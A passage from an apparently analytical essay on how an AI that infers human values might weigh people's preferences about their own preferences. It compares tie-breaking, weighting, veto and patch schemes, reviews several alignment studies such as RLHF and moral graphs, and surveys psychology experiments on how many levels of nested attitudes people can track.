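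Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called the combination of a tiebreaker and a tolerance a lexicographic semiorder. In one of his examples, an employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. He noted that such a rule is particularly appealing when the main scores are unreliable. An AI that estimates people's wants from their behaviour has unreliable scores, so a careful designer could easily end up having it treat small differences as ties.

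Tversky also looked for these cycles in people. He made five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the probability only as a coloured part of a disc, so small differences were easy to overlook. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing gambles far apart.

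Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices tended toward intransitivity. Over five weekly sessions, six of the eight made intransitive choices, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One student described the rule he was using almost exactly. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." After Tversky explained transitivity, the participants were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

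Later researchers have disputed the strength of this evidence. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's analysis did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the intransitive pattern predicted by a variant of the rule. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research cast doubt on the evidence from his gambles.

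The dispute matters less for designing an AI than for psychology, because a machine programmed with a tolerance rule would follow it every time, even if people follow one loosely or not at all. If few people choose this way, the designer also can't defend the cycles as a faithful copy of human choice.

Removing the cycles can bring other problems. For example, the AI could look at the whole menu, keep every option within 1 point of the highest object-level score, and pick the one with the best meta-level score. It would keep the documentary and the videos and recommend the documentary. But if the video site went down, studying would come within 1 point of the best remaining option, and the AI would recommend studying instead. The student wasn't going to watch the videos anyway, so this breaks the principle from the cake example that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third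 that nobody will take.

The AI could instead sort object-level scores into fixed bands and treat all scores in a band as equal. With bands from 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, videos come first, then studying, then the documentary. If the designer moves the edges down by half a point, the documentary comes first, then videos, then studying. This avoids cycles, but the ranking depends on where the designer puts the band edges, which mean nothing to the student.

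### Small weights

Adding the two scores avoids cycles altogether. The AI gives each option the total

object-level score + w × meta-level score

where w is the weight of the meta-level. Each option then has a single number, and numbers can't form a cycle.

Studying scores 2w, the documentary 0.6 + w, and videos 1.2. At w = 0.5 the totals are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so videos rank first. At w = 0.7 they are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, so studying ranks first. All three options tie at w = 0.6, and the order reverses above it. Below that weight, the student's opinion of her own wants doesn't change the ranking.

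The documentary never wins outright, although it looks like the natural compromise. This happens only because the scores are evenly spaced. If its object-level score were 0.7, it would win for any weight between 0.5 and 0.7.

A small weight limits the damage from a bad meta-preference. If meta-level scores run from 0 to 2 and w is 0.1, they can change the gap between two options by at most 0.2. The limit also applies to wise meta-preferences, so if a smoker's craving puts smoking 5 points ahead of not smoking, her wish to quit can't change the result, however strongly she holds it. Strong object-level preferences therefore always decide the result, which conflicts with Armstrong's standard that a strong meta-value should strongly influence it.

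Armstrong has nevertheless suggested something similar for particular people. In the comments on *A theory of human values*, a reader worried that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and Armstrong answered that he would give such people's preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. Somebody would then have to decide whose meta-preferences are terrible, and it can hardly be the person herself. Armstrong's 2018 averaging also makes the weights fall quickly from level to level, but it does so for everyone.

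The size of the weight is also meaningless until the designer puts both scores on a common scale. If the AI recorded meta-level scores from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 2, the turning point would fall from 0.6 to 0.06. Calling a weight small is therefore uninformative unless the designer also states how many points of wanting one point of approval is worth. Choosing the weight when the higher level is unreliable is a statistical problem that requires some estimate of people's errors.

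### Vetoes

With a veto, the AI uses the meta-level only to remove options. Suppose it rules out anything with a meta-level score below 0.5 and picks the remaining option that the student wants most. It would then rule out videos and pick the documentary.

| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Strict tiebreaker | videos, then documentary, then study |
| Tiebreaker with tolerance 1 | cycle |
| Meta-level weight 0.5 | videos, then documentary, then study |
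| Meta-level weight 0.7 | study, then documentary, then videos |
| Veto below 0.5 | documentary, then study (videos excluded) |

A fixed veto produces no cycles, because it removes the same options whatever the AI compares them with. It differs most from a small weight when an object-level preference is very strong. If the student's wish to watch videos scored 1,000, the AI would let her watch under a weight of 0.1 but not under a veto. A mistaken meta-preference can therefore do much more harm as a veto than as a small weight.

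In Kanwal and Tran's design, meta-preferences work roughly as vetoes. The AI tries to improve a person's estimated well-being, but it may use only policies that meet certain constraints, some with a numerical tolerance. One constraint limits how far the AI may move her preferences from the course they would have taken under a baseline policy. It caps both the total change and the change in any single step. Another limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

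Those limits come from the designers. Kanwal and Tran propose five such meta-preferences as one possible set and leave the tolerances for later research. A person may well disagree with the limits. Someone desperate to stop wanting cigarettes, for example, may want her preferences changed as fast as possible, and a cap on each step would slow her down. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that a baseline of no intervention helps to limit manipulation but isn't sufficient where a person's preferences already involve harms such as addiction.

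Vetoes can also rule out every option. If the student's threshold were 2.5, the AI would have to reject all three options, and the designers would need a default rule for that case. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar problem with a criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function considered. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, and in realistic cases it may often be the only policy that does.

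A veto could be limited to unusual situations. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong wants the AI to copy how people trade one preference against another, including in imagined situations far from their present lives. He suggests that meta-preferences may constrain preferences in very distant situations. The AI could then follow the student's usual trade-offs on ordinary evenings, and her meta-preferences would limit only what it inferred about lives quite unlike hers.

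### Steiner's patches

Steiner's proposal is meant to cover all the higher levels, unlike the rules so far, which use only one. He prefers to treat higher levels as patches to the object level, meaning corrections that converge rapidly. The AI starts with what people want, adjusts that somewhat based on what they think of their wants, and makes a smaller adjustment for the level above. He contrasts this with the "generator" camp, which treats each level as an important source of the level below and looks for a fixed point.

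The levels in a patch scheme can come from different models of a person. An AI might learn object-level preferences from what people do and the corrections from how they talk about it. In Steiner's sketch of how this could work, the AI has already learned concepts from a large amount of data, and the designers use examples to pick out its concept of what humans want. They then pick out a slightly different concept, what humans would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be, and the difference between the two serves as the patch.

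Steiner emphasises that the AI would find a representative picture of improvement rather than simulate anybody's self-improvement. Similarly, people can answer "what would someone do if they were a better person?" without imagining years of moral growth, because they already have an idea of what a better person looks like. When people's views conflict, the AI would average them, so minor inconsistencies would have minor effects, while strongly opposed views might cancel out.

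This makes reflection easy, but the AI's existing picture of a better person may be a cliché. If people commonly imagine that better people want less pleasure, the patch will take pleasure away from everyone, including those who would reject that idea after thinking about it. Steiner also acknowledged that the AI's concepts may not match human ones and that designers might want a more explicit simulation of how people reflect. The sketch doesn't limit the size of the corrections, so the AI's picture of improved humans could differ greatly from its picture of actual ones.

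### What an early stop can miss

If the corrections do shrink fast enough, simple arithmetic gives the most that an early stop can miss. Suppose the level 1 correction to an option's score is at most 4 points, and each later correction is at most 0.4 times the size of the one before. The level 2 correction is then at most 1.6, the level 3 correction at most 0.64, and so on. An AI that stops after level 1 leaves out at most

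1.6 + 0.64 + 0.256 + … = 1.6 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 2.67

In general, if the level 1 correction is at most c and each later correction is at most r times the one before it, with r below 1, stopping after level K leaves an error of at most c × r^K / (1 − r). With c = 4 and r = 0.4, ignoring every meta-level could leave an error of up to 6.67 points. Stopping after level 2 leaves at most 1.07, and after level 3 at most 0.43. If the corrections alternate in direction, as the student's guilt and her distrust of it do, they partly cancel and the error is smaller.

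The bound applies to one option, but when the AI compares two, their errors may lie in opposite directions, so after level 1 only a lead of more than 5.33 points is certain to hold. A lead of a point or two, as in the earlier example of videos against study, would be far too small to guarantee the order.

The bound depends on the ratio r. In that example the corrections were 3, 2.4 and 1.2, so the level 2 correction was 0.8 times the level 1 correction. If 0.8 were the only safe value for r, the bound after level 1 would be 12 points, which is more than any of the scores. If corrections don't shrink, there is no such bound. Corrections of 4 points in the same direction add up without limit, and if corrections alternate between +4 and −4, the total never settles. Even corrections that shrink towards zero can add up without limit, as they do when the correction at level k is 4/k (4, 2, 1.33,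 1 and so on) and all have the same sign.

An AI that stops early can't measure the corrections it leaves out, so r has to be an assumption about levels nobody has examined. A designer could enforce it by capping every correction at 0.4 times the previous one. The student's distrust would then restore 1.2 points to watching instead of 2.4, for a score of 3.2, and no number of further levels could raise watching to the 4 that studying scores. Stopping at level 1 would be safe, but only because the cap overrules the student, whose own view at level 2 was that watching should score 4.4.

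Steiner's worry that the recursion may explode fits some ordinary cases. Someone may decide to disregard every standard she holds only because her parents held it. That one level 2 preference could overturn dozens of her level 1 opinions about food, money, work and sex, and change her life more than any one of those opinions did.

### Why communication settles

Steiner based his hope on communication, where people manage with a few layers of modelling each other. A driver who used only the lowest layer would treat other drivers as machines that react to flashing lights. With each further layer, he has to assume something more specific about how they reason.

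In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, John Wentworth gives a small example in which this kind of reasoning stops by itself. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages. Bob first interprets the messages literally. He then takes into account that Alice chose the message most likely to lead a literal listener to the right object. He repeats this reasoning with the improved listener in place of the literal one.

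| Message | Literal meaning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | circle | circle | circle |
| "My object is red" | circle or triangle, ½ each | triangle | triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | any object, ⅓ each | square | square |

If Alice had the circle, she would have said it was round, so "red" must mean the triangle. If she had either red object, she would have sent a more helpful message than the one about the pipe, so that message must mean the square. The calculation has converged after one round, so Bob loses nothing by stopping there.

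It converges because each round only rules out ways Alice might have used a message, and Bob never restores what he has ruled out. There are only nine pairs of object and message, so he must eventually run out of pairs to remove. But with meta-preferences, a higher level can restore what a lower one removed, as the student's distrust of her guilt did, so there is no similar guarantee that the process ends.

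Wentworth also points out that many other conventions would satisfy the fixed-point condition, in which Alice chooses her message to suit Bob's final interpretation. Bob reaches his because he starts from the literal meanings. So even if a person's preferences did settle down, the result could depend on the AI's starting point, and an error in its first estimate of what she wants might remain after every later correction.

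The example also assumes that Alice reasons perfectly. Wentworth says that people don't reliably think through many levels of what their words imply, and that an AI would need a model of how people actually choose their words. One commenter mentioned research that found taking people literally improved robustness, presumably because the literal reading doesn't exclude things people sometimes mean. If a careless Alice has the circle and says only that it is red, the literal Bob still gives the circle an even chance, while the Bob who reasoned one round further has ruled it out.

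## Systems that ask people for one level of reflection

Several recent designs stop at level 1, though their designers rarely describe this as a choice. The cutoff follows from what the designers decide to ask people and how they decide to use the answers. Finding it requires checking where each design stops relying on people's own judgements and starts applying the designers' rules.

### Comparisons of answers

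RLHF uses only level 0 preferences. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* how developers train a second model to turn paid labelers' comparisons into a score for each answer. No one asks the labelers whether they are happy with their preferences.

The statistical model supplies the rule above level 0. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that the most common model of human choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility to the person and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose β is 1 and a labeler chooses a flattering answer over a blunt one 73% of the time. Under this model, the flattering answer is worth one unit more to her, because e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73, and the other 27% of her choices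 count as noise. The calculation is the same if she is ashamed of liking flattery. The formula treats errors as random, so it can't represent a preference that someone consistently acts on but disowns.

More comparisons wouldn't solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that absurd explanations fit a person's choices just as well as sensible ones. One such explanation is that she always tries to get what she doesn't want. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones. A designer therefore needs other evidence about which choices a person stands by, and the obvious way to get it is to ask her.

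### Asking people for their reasons

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks users to reflect on their values. A user names a value, such as respectfulness, that she wants an AI agent to follow. The system sorts examples of the agent's behaviour into clusters, shows her a typical example from each, and asks whether it is respectful and why. A language model then suggests which features she seems to be relying on, along with others she hasn't mentioned, and she explains which of them matter to her. If this changes her mind, she goes back to the examples. The process ends when she confirms that her view is stable.

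Next, the language model estimates how likely each new example is to count as respectful, and the user explains her view of the example with the most uncertain estimate. From then on, the language model judges the agent's behaviour on her behalf, with the whole conversation in its prompt.

The user's verdicts on the examples are level 0 preferences, since they concern what the agent should do. Her answers about features may reach level 1. If she says only that she was checking whether the agent stayed in its own area, she is describing a level 0 preference, but if she decides that this ought to matter less to her, she is judging that preference. Repeating the loop does not raise the level. A level 2 question would be about the reflection itself, such as whether she is glad that a language model's suggestions changed her idea of respect. This question is relevant in practice, because five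 participants in the first study reconsidered their definitions after seeing the suggested alternatives.

Above level 1, the default rule is the language model's interpretation of the conversation. Neither a formula nor the user determines how much a second thought should count against a first reaction.

Blair and colleagues tested the system on two small groups from the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards behaved respectfully. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. To save time, the researchers limited each person to one round of each loop. Everyone then labelled the same 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well several methods predicted each person's labels for 20 scenarios left out of training.

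| Method | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Driving (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples, no reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue added 9 points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). The dialogue used four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, while the networks learned from 30 plain labels per person. With so few examples, it did well on respect, where participants disagreed more. On driving, learning from plain labels without reflection beat it by 12 points or more, although a network trained separately for each person on pictures of the scenes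 reached only 67%. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when people's values differ and examples are scarce.

One level of reflection can help a system predict what people will say later. The studies don't show whether it improves what people say, because they measured success against participants' own labels. Even the better prediction may have little to do with reflection, because the system with the dialogue had more information about each person. Blair and colleagues report that it did better even for people whose opinions were fixed. Participants also labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so if it changed someone's mind, their labels changed too. This favoured the system that had the dialogue in its prompt.

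Seven of the 21 participants in the first study and one of the nine in the second went through the reflective loop "for one iteration", which presumably means that they revised their views and returned to the examples. With only one iteration, the studies can't show whether another would have changed those views again. They also don't test a second level, which would require asking some participants to assess their own reflections and comparing the results with those of participants who stopped at level 1.

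### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues used people's reflections to rank values for a whole population. Each participant chose one of three requests that someone might send to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or somebody asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

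Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when they made similar choices, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It tried to keep only the criteria the person saw as part of living well and leave out those that were just a means to something else. It summarised the remaining criteria on a "values card".

GPT-4 next wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues defined value A as wiser than value B in some context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B, because A makes clear what was important about B or balances it with other values. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, and these arrows made up the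 "moral graph". For instance, participants judged igniting a child's curiosity to be wiser than instilling discipline, since both aim at something like a sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better.

Wanting ChatGPT to encourage curiosity is a level 0 preference. Judging it a wiser value than discipline is a level 1 judgement. Participants were not asked for a level 2 judgement about whether wisdom in this special sense should settle the matter, as the researchers had already decided that it would. The researchers had also chosen to combine the answers by taking a majority vote for each arrow and then applying PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages.

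Under PageRank, a value gains points from every value with an arrow leading to it, and gains more from those with more points. Suppose one arrow leads from B to A and another from A to D. A and D would tie if we only counted arrows, with one each. But if every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total, B has 1 point, A has 1.85 and D has about 2.57. D finishes well ahead of B even if nobody compared the two. Every arrow in the chain is still a level 1 judgement, so a longer chain doesn't reach a higher level. The method also assumes that people who accept both arrows would accept the jump from B to D. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seems to hold for at least one step, and that it needs more research.

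The same level 1 judgements can favour different values depending on the rule designers use to rank them. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said they had had or considered one. The value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of those conversations. As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly when values were ranked by direct votes. The researchers regard the rise as a sign that PageRank brings out expertise, but it is a single example.

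The study had 500 participants, representative of the American population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle that the researchers ignored when they combined the results. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. For comparison, two groups of 300 used pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. One group suggested rules for a chatbot and the other discussed the abortion question. The moral graph scored higher on every measure of legitimacy that the researchers compared.

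One survey question came close to level 2. Participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position. An appendix to the paper contains a stronger claim, that people whose value had lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own in 89% of cases. These are different findings, since somebody can accept a vote as fair and still think the majority was wrong. Even if the stronger claim is correct, participants were assessing other people's level 1 judgements instead of their own, and their answers did not change the graph. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a system included a second level.

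It is also not entirely clear how much the level 1 judgements reveal. GPT-4 wrote every story so that the change of values would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by giving other participants the same story in reverse. If many of them also approved of the reversed change, the arrows would mostly measure how persuasively GPT-4 tells stories.

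The researchers also mixed values from different scenarios and asked participants which would be wise in their own scenario. People chose 38.2% of the values from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply beyond the cases that produced them. People may instead not have been choosing very carefully, though the researchers had picked values close to each participant's own, which would have made the differences harder to see.

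An interview can also lose some of what a person thinks about her own values. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot summed up her view as "Religious Adherence", meaning that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which was odd because the project meant to build one graph from everybody's values. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting the value. The published transcript contains no corrected card. Her condition was a judgement about how widely her own value should apply, which is the kind of level 1 information the project needed.

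Klingefjord and colleagues left training an AI on the graph to later work, so the survey measured people's opinions of the graph, not of a system that follows it. They also hoped that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values and arrows for humans to check. That would give people many more level 1 judgements to review without adding a level.

### Building the test of improvement into the design

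In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to institutions such as markets and governments. They want "thick" models of value, which include a view of what values are and how they relate. One suggestion is to accept a new value when it improves on an old one, either by correcting an error or omission or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for the person you are talking to might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Edelman and colleagues would use such tests, which are essentially the moral graph's tests of wisdom, to tell moral growth from drift or manipulation. They also suggest that moral graphs could guide AI representatives that act for the public in new situations without polling people each time.

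They also object to repairing preferences with meta-preferences, because they think every such repair means "importing thick normative concepts from outside the preference framework". If a system is to follow the preferences people would have with full information, someone has to define full information, and a ranking of options doesn't contain that definition. This is a good objection, and it amounts to saying that a design always needs a default rule. But it applies to thick models too. Someone has to decide that correcting omissions makes a value better, and a person who thinks inherited values should stay as they are may reject that test.

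Thick models do have the advantage that their designers state the rule openly. Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar, which restricts the form of what people can say but not the content. The comparison is a little generous, because a grammar doesn't rank sentences the way a moral graph ranks values. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Their human evidence for moral graphs is the 2024 study, which they summarise as 89% agreeing that both the process and the output were fair. This is a third version of that figure.

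### Fixing the meta-preferences in advance

Kanwal and Tran don't ask people for meta-preferences. They set five themselves: the limits on influence and on later dissatisfaction, a limit on inner conflict, a ban on making people's factual errors worse, and a preference for keeping a person's options open when the AI is unsure what she wants. They give formulas for all of these except the last.

The limit on inner conflict shows how much depends on the designers' choice of formula. At each step t, the AI measures how strongly the layers of a person's preferences disagree, multiplies the result by γ^t so that later conflicts count for less, and adds everything up. The total must stay below a tolerance. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is 1.5. The AI may then cause a single sharp conflict of 1 at the start, because the total is only 1, but not a mild conflict of 0.2 that never goes away, because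 that adds up to nearly 2 over a long period. A vegetarian who is glad that she still feels a small pang about wearing leather, and who dreads a crisis of conscience, would want the opposite. Her wish is a level 1 preference, but the designers' formula overrides it.

The ban on worsening factual errors applies only to factual beliefs that shape what people want, not to moral disagreements. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier research on students, whose preferences about education rested partly on mistaken theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories.

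The person influences the outcome only through the limit on later dissatisfaction, which depends on the preferences she has at the end. Her judgement can be a level 1 judgement, because the course of events she judges includes changes in her own preferences. However, the AI may have helped form the preferences she judges with, and the result also depends on when the designers choose to ask her.

Suppose an AI gradually talks the student out of her guilt about watching videos. After a few years she may be content, in which case the AI passes the final test. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, so a rule written by the designers replaces a check that the student's own level 2 judgement might have provided. Whether the limit works depends on how much influence the designers allow. The proposal is a formal sketch without a human study, so it provides no evidence about whether people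 would accept these five meta-preferences as their own.

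## How many levels people can keep in mind

Stopping early would make little difference if people's preferences about their own preferences ended, or became confused, after a few levels. A remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests that they might. Writing about communication among monkeys, he guessed that most people can keep track of "only about five or six orders" of nested attitudes, even in the best circumstances. He did not measure this limit, and he made the point jokingly, in a sentence that nests about nine orders and that hardly anyone can follow at first reading.

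Dennett's count includes the thinker's own attitude, so a level k meta-preference involves k + 1 orders. Wanting to watch videos is one order, and wishing not to want that makes two. Five orders therefore correspond to level 4, and six to level 5. The highest numerical cutoff in the designs described so far is K = 3. If Dennett was right, people can follow at least one more level, and his remark is a poor reason for stopping at level 1 or 2.

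Psychologists have used stories about what characters think about one another's thoughts to test how many layers people can keep in mind. Some psychologists count the participant's own thought as a layer and others don't. To make the results comparable, "depth" here means the number of attitudes inside the participant's own thought, so a question about what Ann thinks Bob wants has depth 2. Depth 5 corresponds to a level 5 meta-preference, because someone who holds one has five further attitudes in mind.

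### Tests with stories

Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) gave 77 undergraduates a test of this kind. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that their accuracy dropped from 85% at depth 4 to below 50% at depth 5. This is almost exactly where Dennett would have expected a drop. Participants still answered more than 90% of the control questions correctly, so they hadn't simply forgotten the story.

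But O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, found serious faults in a later version of the test. Seven of its 50 questions about mental states had no answer in the story, and 13 were less deep than they looked. One, meant to have depth 4, asked whether Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, that Edward wanted to marry Susan, and that Jim would have liked to marry Susan. Those are separate chains, none deeper than 2.

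O'Grady and colleagues made new films for 66 students in Edinburgh, with plots that went down to depth 7. Actors performed some of the stories, and a storyteller narrated others. For each question, the students chose which of two clips fitted the story. They were right about 90% of the time, and depth made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Acting the scenes out didn't make students more accurate at greater depths, but it may have made the questions easier. Students replayed the narrated clips more often as depth increased, but not the acted clips about mental states. Their confidence in their answers about mental states also fell with depth.

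Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in writing with 117 students. The students also beat chance at every depth up to 7, but became less accurate as depth increased.

Both experiments show that people can check a deeply nested claim that somebody else has put together, which may be much easier than working out the chain themselves. One pair of options, for example, differs only in whether Stephen knows that Elaine is aware of how Bernard feels about dating her. Participants can take everything after the first verb as given and judge only the outermost link. Jones and colleagues therefore showed some participants a single statement to mark true or false, and accuracy was only slightly lower, at 81% instead of 85%. But even a single statement spells out the whole chain.

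Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, tested the harder task. They had noticed that people could often answer the older questions by following only part of the chain. For one question of depth 9, 14 of the 16 shortened versions had the same answer as the full one. They wrote new stories in which most shortened chains led to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing moves from a box to a bush, then under a car, and so on, while different family members are watching. Participants had to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is.

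The story stayed on the screen. Participants chose from seven answers, so a guess would be right 14% of the time. The same 66 people got 80% of the older depth 5 questions right but only 17% of the new ones. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 77% knew it for the older stories and 3% for the new ones. A moderate bonus for correct answers had no significant effect.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains more exactly how a question can be shallower than its wording. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and each knows that the others are watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has depth 4 as worded, but it can be answered from that one event. A question requires depth 4 reasoning only if a different event settles each layer. The researchers wrote questions that met this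 requirement and tried some on people, who couldn't reread the stories. Participants answered 41.7% of the depth 4 questions correctly when a shortcut was available and 6.7% when none was.

| Experiment | Depth | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall | 5 | questions about a story | below 50% |
| O'Grady and colleagues | 1 to 7 | choose between two clips | about 90% |
| Jones and colleagues | 1 to 7 | choose between two texts | 85% |
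| Wilson and colleagues, older stories | 5 | choose from seven answers | 80% |
| Wilson and colleagues, new stories | 5 | choose from seven answers | 17% |
| You and colleagues, with shortcuts | 4 | questions about a story | 41.7% |
| You and colleagues, without shortcuts | 4 | questions about a story | 6.7% |

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey, collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK and reported that adults were right about 98% of the statements at nominal depth 4 and 82% at depth 5. These figures are less encouraging than they look because they describe the majority's answer to each statement, which can be right nearly every time even when many individuals are wrong. An analysis by You and colleagues also found that none of the statements needed more than three separate events.

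### Games and sentences

Results from strategic games suggest an even lower limit. In a "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others all reason this way and pick 33, the best choice is 22. Further steps lead to 15 and eventually to zero. Wilson and colleagues, drawing on work by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), report that most people who play once pick between 20 and 35, which fits one or two steps of reasoning. Groups have averaged four or five steps only when researchers selected people for analytic skill or offered them large rewards.

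A player who takes only a few steps may be able to take more. Someone who sees that the reasoning leads to zero should still pick about 22 if she expects the others to stop at 33. The games therefore measure how deeply people think others will reason as well as how deeply they reason themselves.

Language has a similar pattern. Grammar allows any number of clauses nested inside one another, but in large collections of real speech and writing, people rarely nest more than one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the limits in language, games and stories have the same explanation, which is that the possibilities multiply with each layer and soon overload working memory. In a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, an onlooker has four possible beliefs to consider at depth 1 and 64 at depth 5.

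This evidence suggests that Dennett's figure of five or six orders is probably too high for someone working without help. Most people seem comfortable with two layers in everyday reasoning, and they show little sign of ability at depth 4 or 5 on tests that block shortcuts.

### From other people's beliefs to one's own preferences

These experiments tested how well people keep track of several other people's beliefs, and none measured meta-preferences. The student with her videos has to keep track of only herself, which should make her task easier. The number of characters and places seems to have caused some of the difficulty in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. Adults made mistakes on depth 2 questions about the new stories, although many five- and six-year-olds can answer depth 2 questions about simple stories.

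In another way, the student's task is harder. The story specifies where the drawing is and who saw it move, but nothing comparable shows whether she really distrusts her guilt. She has no text to reread when she gets confused, and a researcher has no correct answers to compare hers with.

Being able to understand a preference at some level is also different from having one. Someone might understand a sentence about her doubts about her distrust of her guilt and find that she has no such doubts. A person can also acquire a level 3 preference without ever facing a level 3 question. The student may feel guilty in March, start to distrust the guilt in May, and begin to doubt that distrust in July because she notices it is convenient. At each point she is judging one attitude she already has, so she doesn't need to keep all the levels in mind.

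### Mistakes that a cutoff would and wouldn't remove

If the AI asks the student how she feels about her doubts about her distrust of her guilt, she may lose track and answer at random. Participants did hardly better than chance on Wilson and colleagues' new stories, so people probably lose track often at high levels. A cutoff handles this well, because the AI learns nothing about the student from a random answer and so loses nothing by not asking.

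Another mistake is to follow the chain but get its direction wrong. Each of the student's meta-preferences pulls against the preference below it, so someone who slips once ends up on the wrong side. O'Grady and colleagues' wrong options were mostly reversals of this kind, with "knows" in place of "doesn't know", and the students chose them about one time in ten. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of reversing the direction at each level, independently of the others. The chance that she gets the final direction right is then

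(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

after n levels, because two reversals cancel out. This gives 90% after one level, 82% after two, 76% after three and 66% after five. A cutoff removes the slips above it, but not those below. It also removes the answers that were right, which at these rates are still the majority.

Answering a simpler question than the one asked is a harder mistake to notice. You et al. examined the wrong answers of two openly available language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At depth 4, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been right for a shallower question. People did much better when shortcuts were available, which suggests that they also answer simpler questions.

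Suppose the AI asks the student whether she approves of her guilt, but she answers the easier question of whether she feels guilty. She says yes, so the AI records that she approves of the guilt, although she distrusts it. In the earlier example, watching videos then scores 2 instead of 4.4, and the AI tells her to study.

A cutoff at level 1 would give the same result, since it also takes the guilt at face value. By answering the simpler question, the student has in effect stopped at level 1 herself. The cutoff is of some use because it keeps a false statement out of the AI's records, but it doesn't reveal what she thinks. The AI might learn that by asking about two cases that separate guilt from approval of guilt, for example whether she would be relieved or worried if the guilt disappeared overnight.

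People also make up answers on the spot. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers ask someone to choose between two options, such as photographs of faces, then secretly hand over the rejected one and ask why the person chose it. Many people don't notice the swap and explain a choice they never made, and their explanations can sound sincere.

No cutoff removes this mistake, because it happens even with simple choices at level 0. It is probably more common at higher levels, where fewer people have a settled view to report, so a cutoff does reduce it. But a student who has never wondered whether she approves of her viewing habits can invent an answer even at level 1. Asking her again some weeks later, in different words, would be a better check. That may also fail if she has since adopted the invented answer, and it is then unclear whether it's still a mistake.

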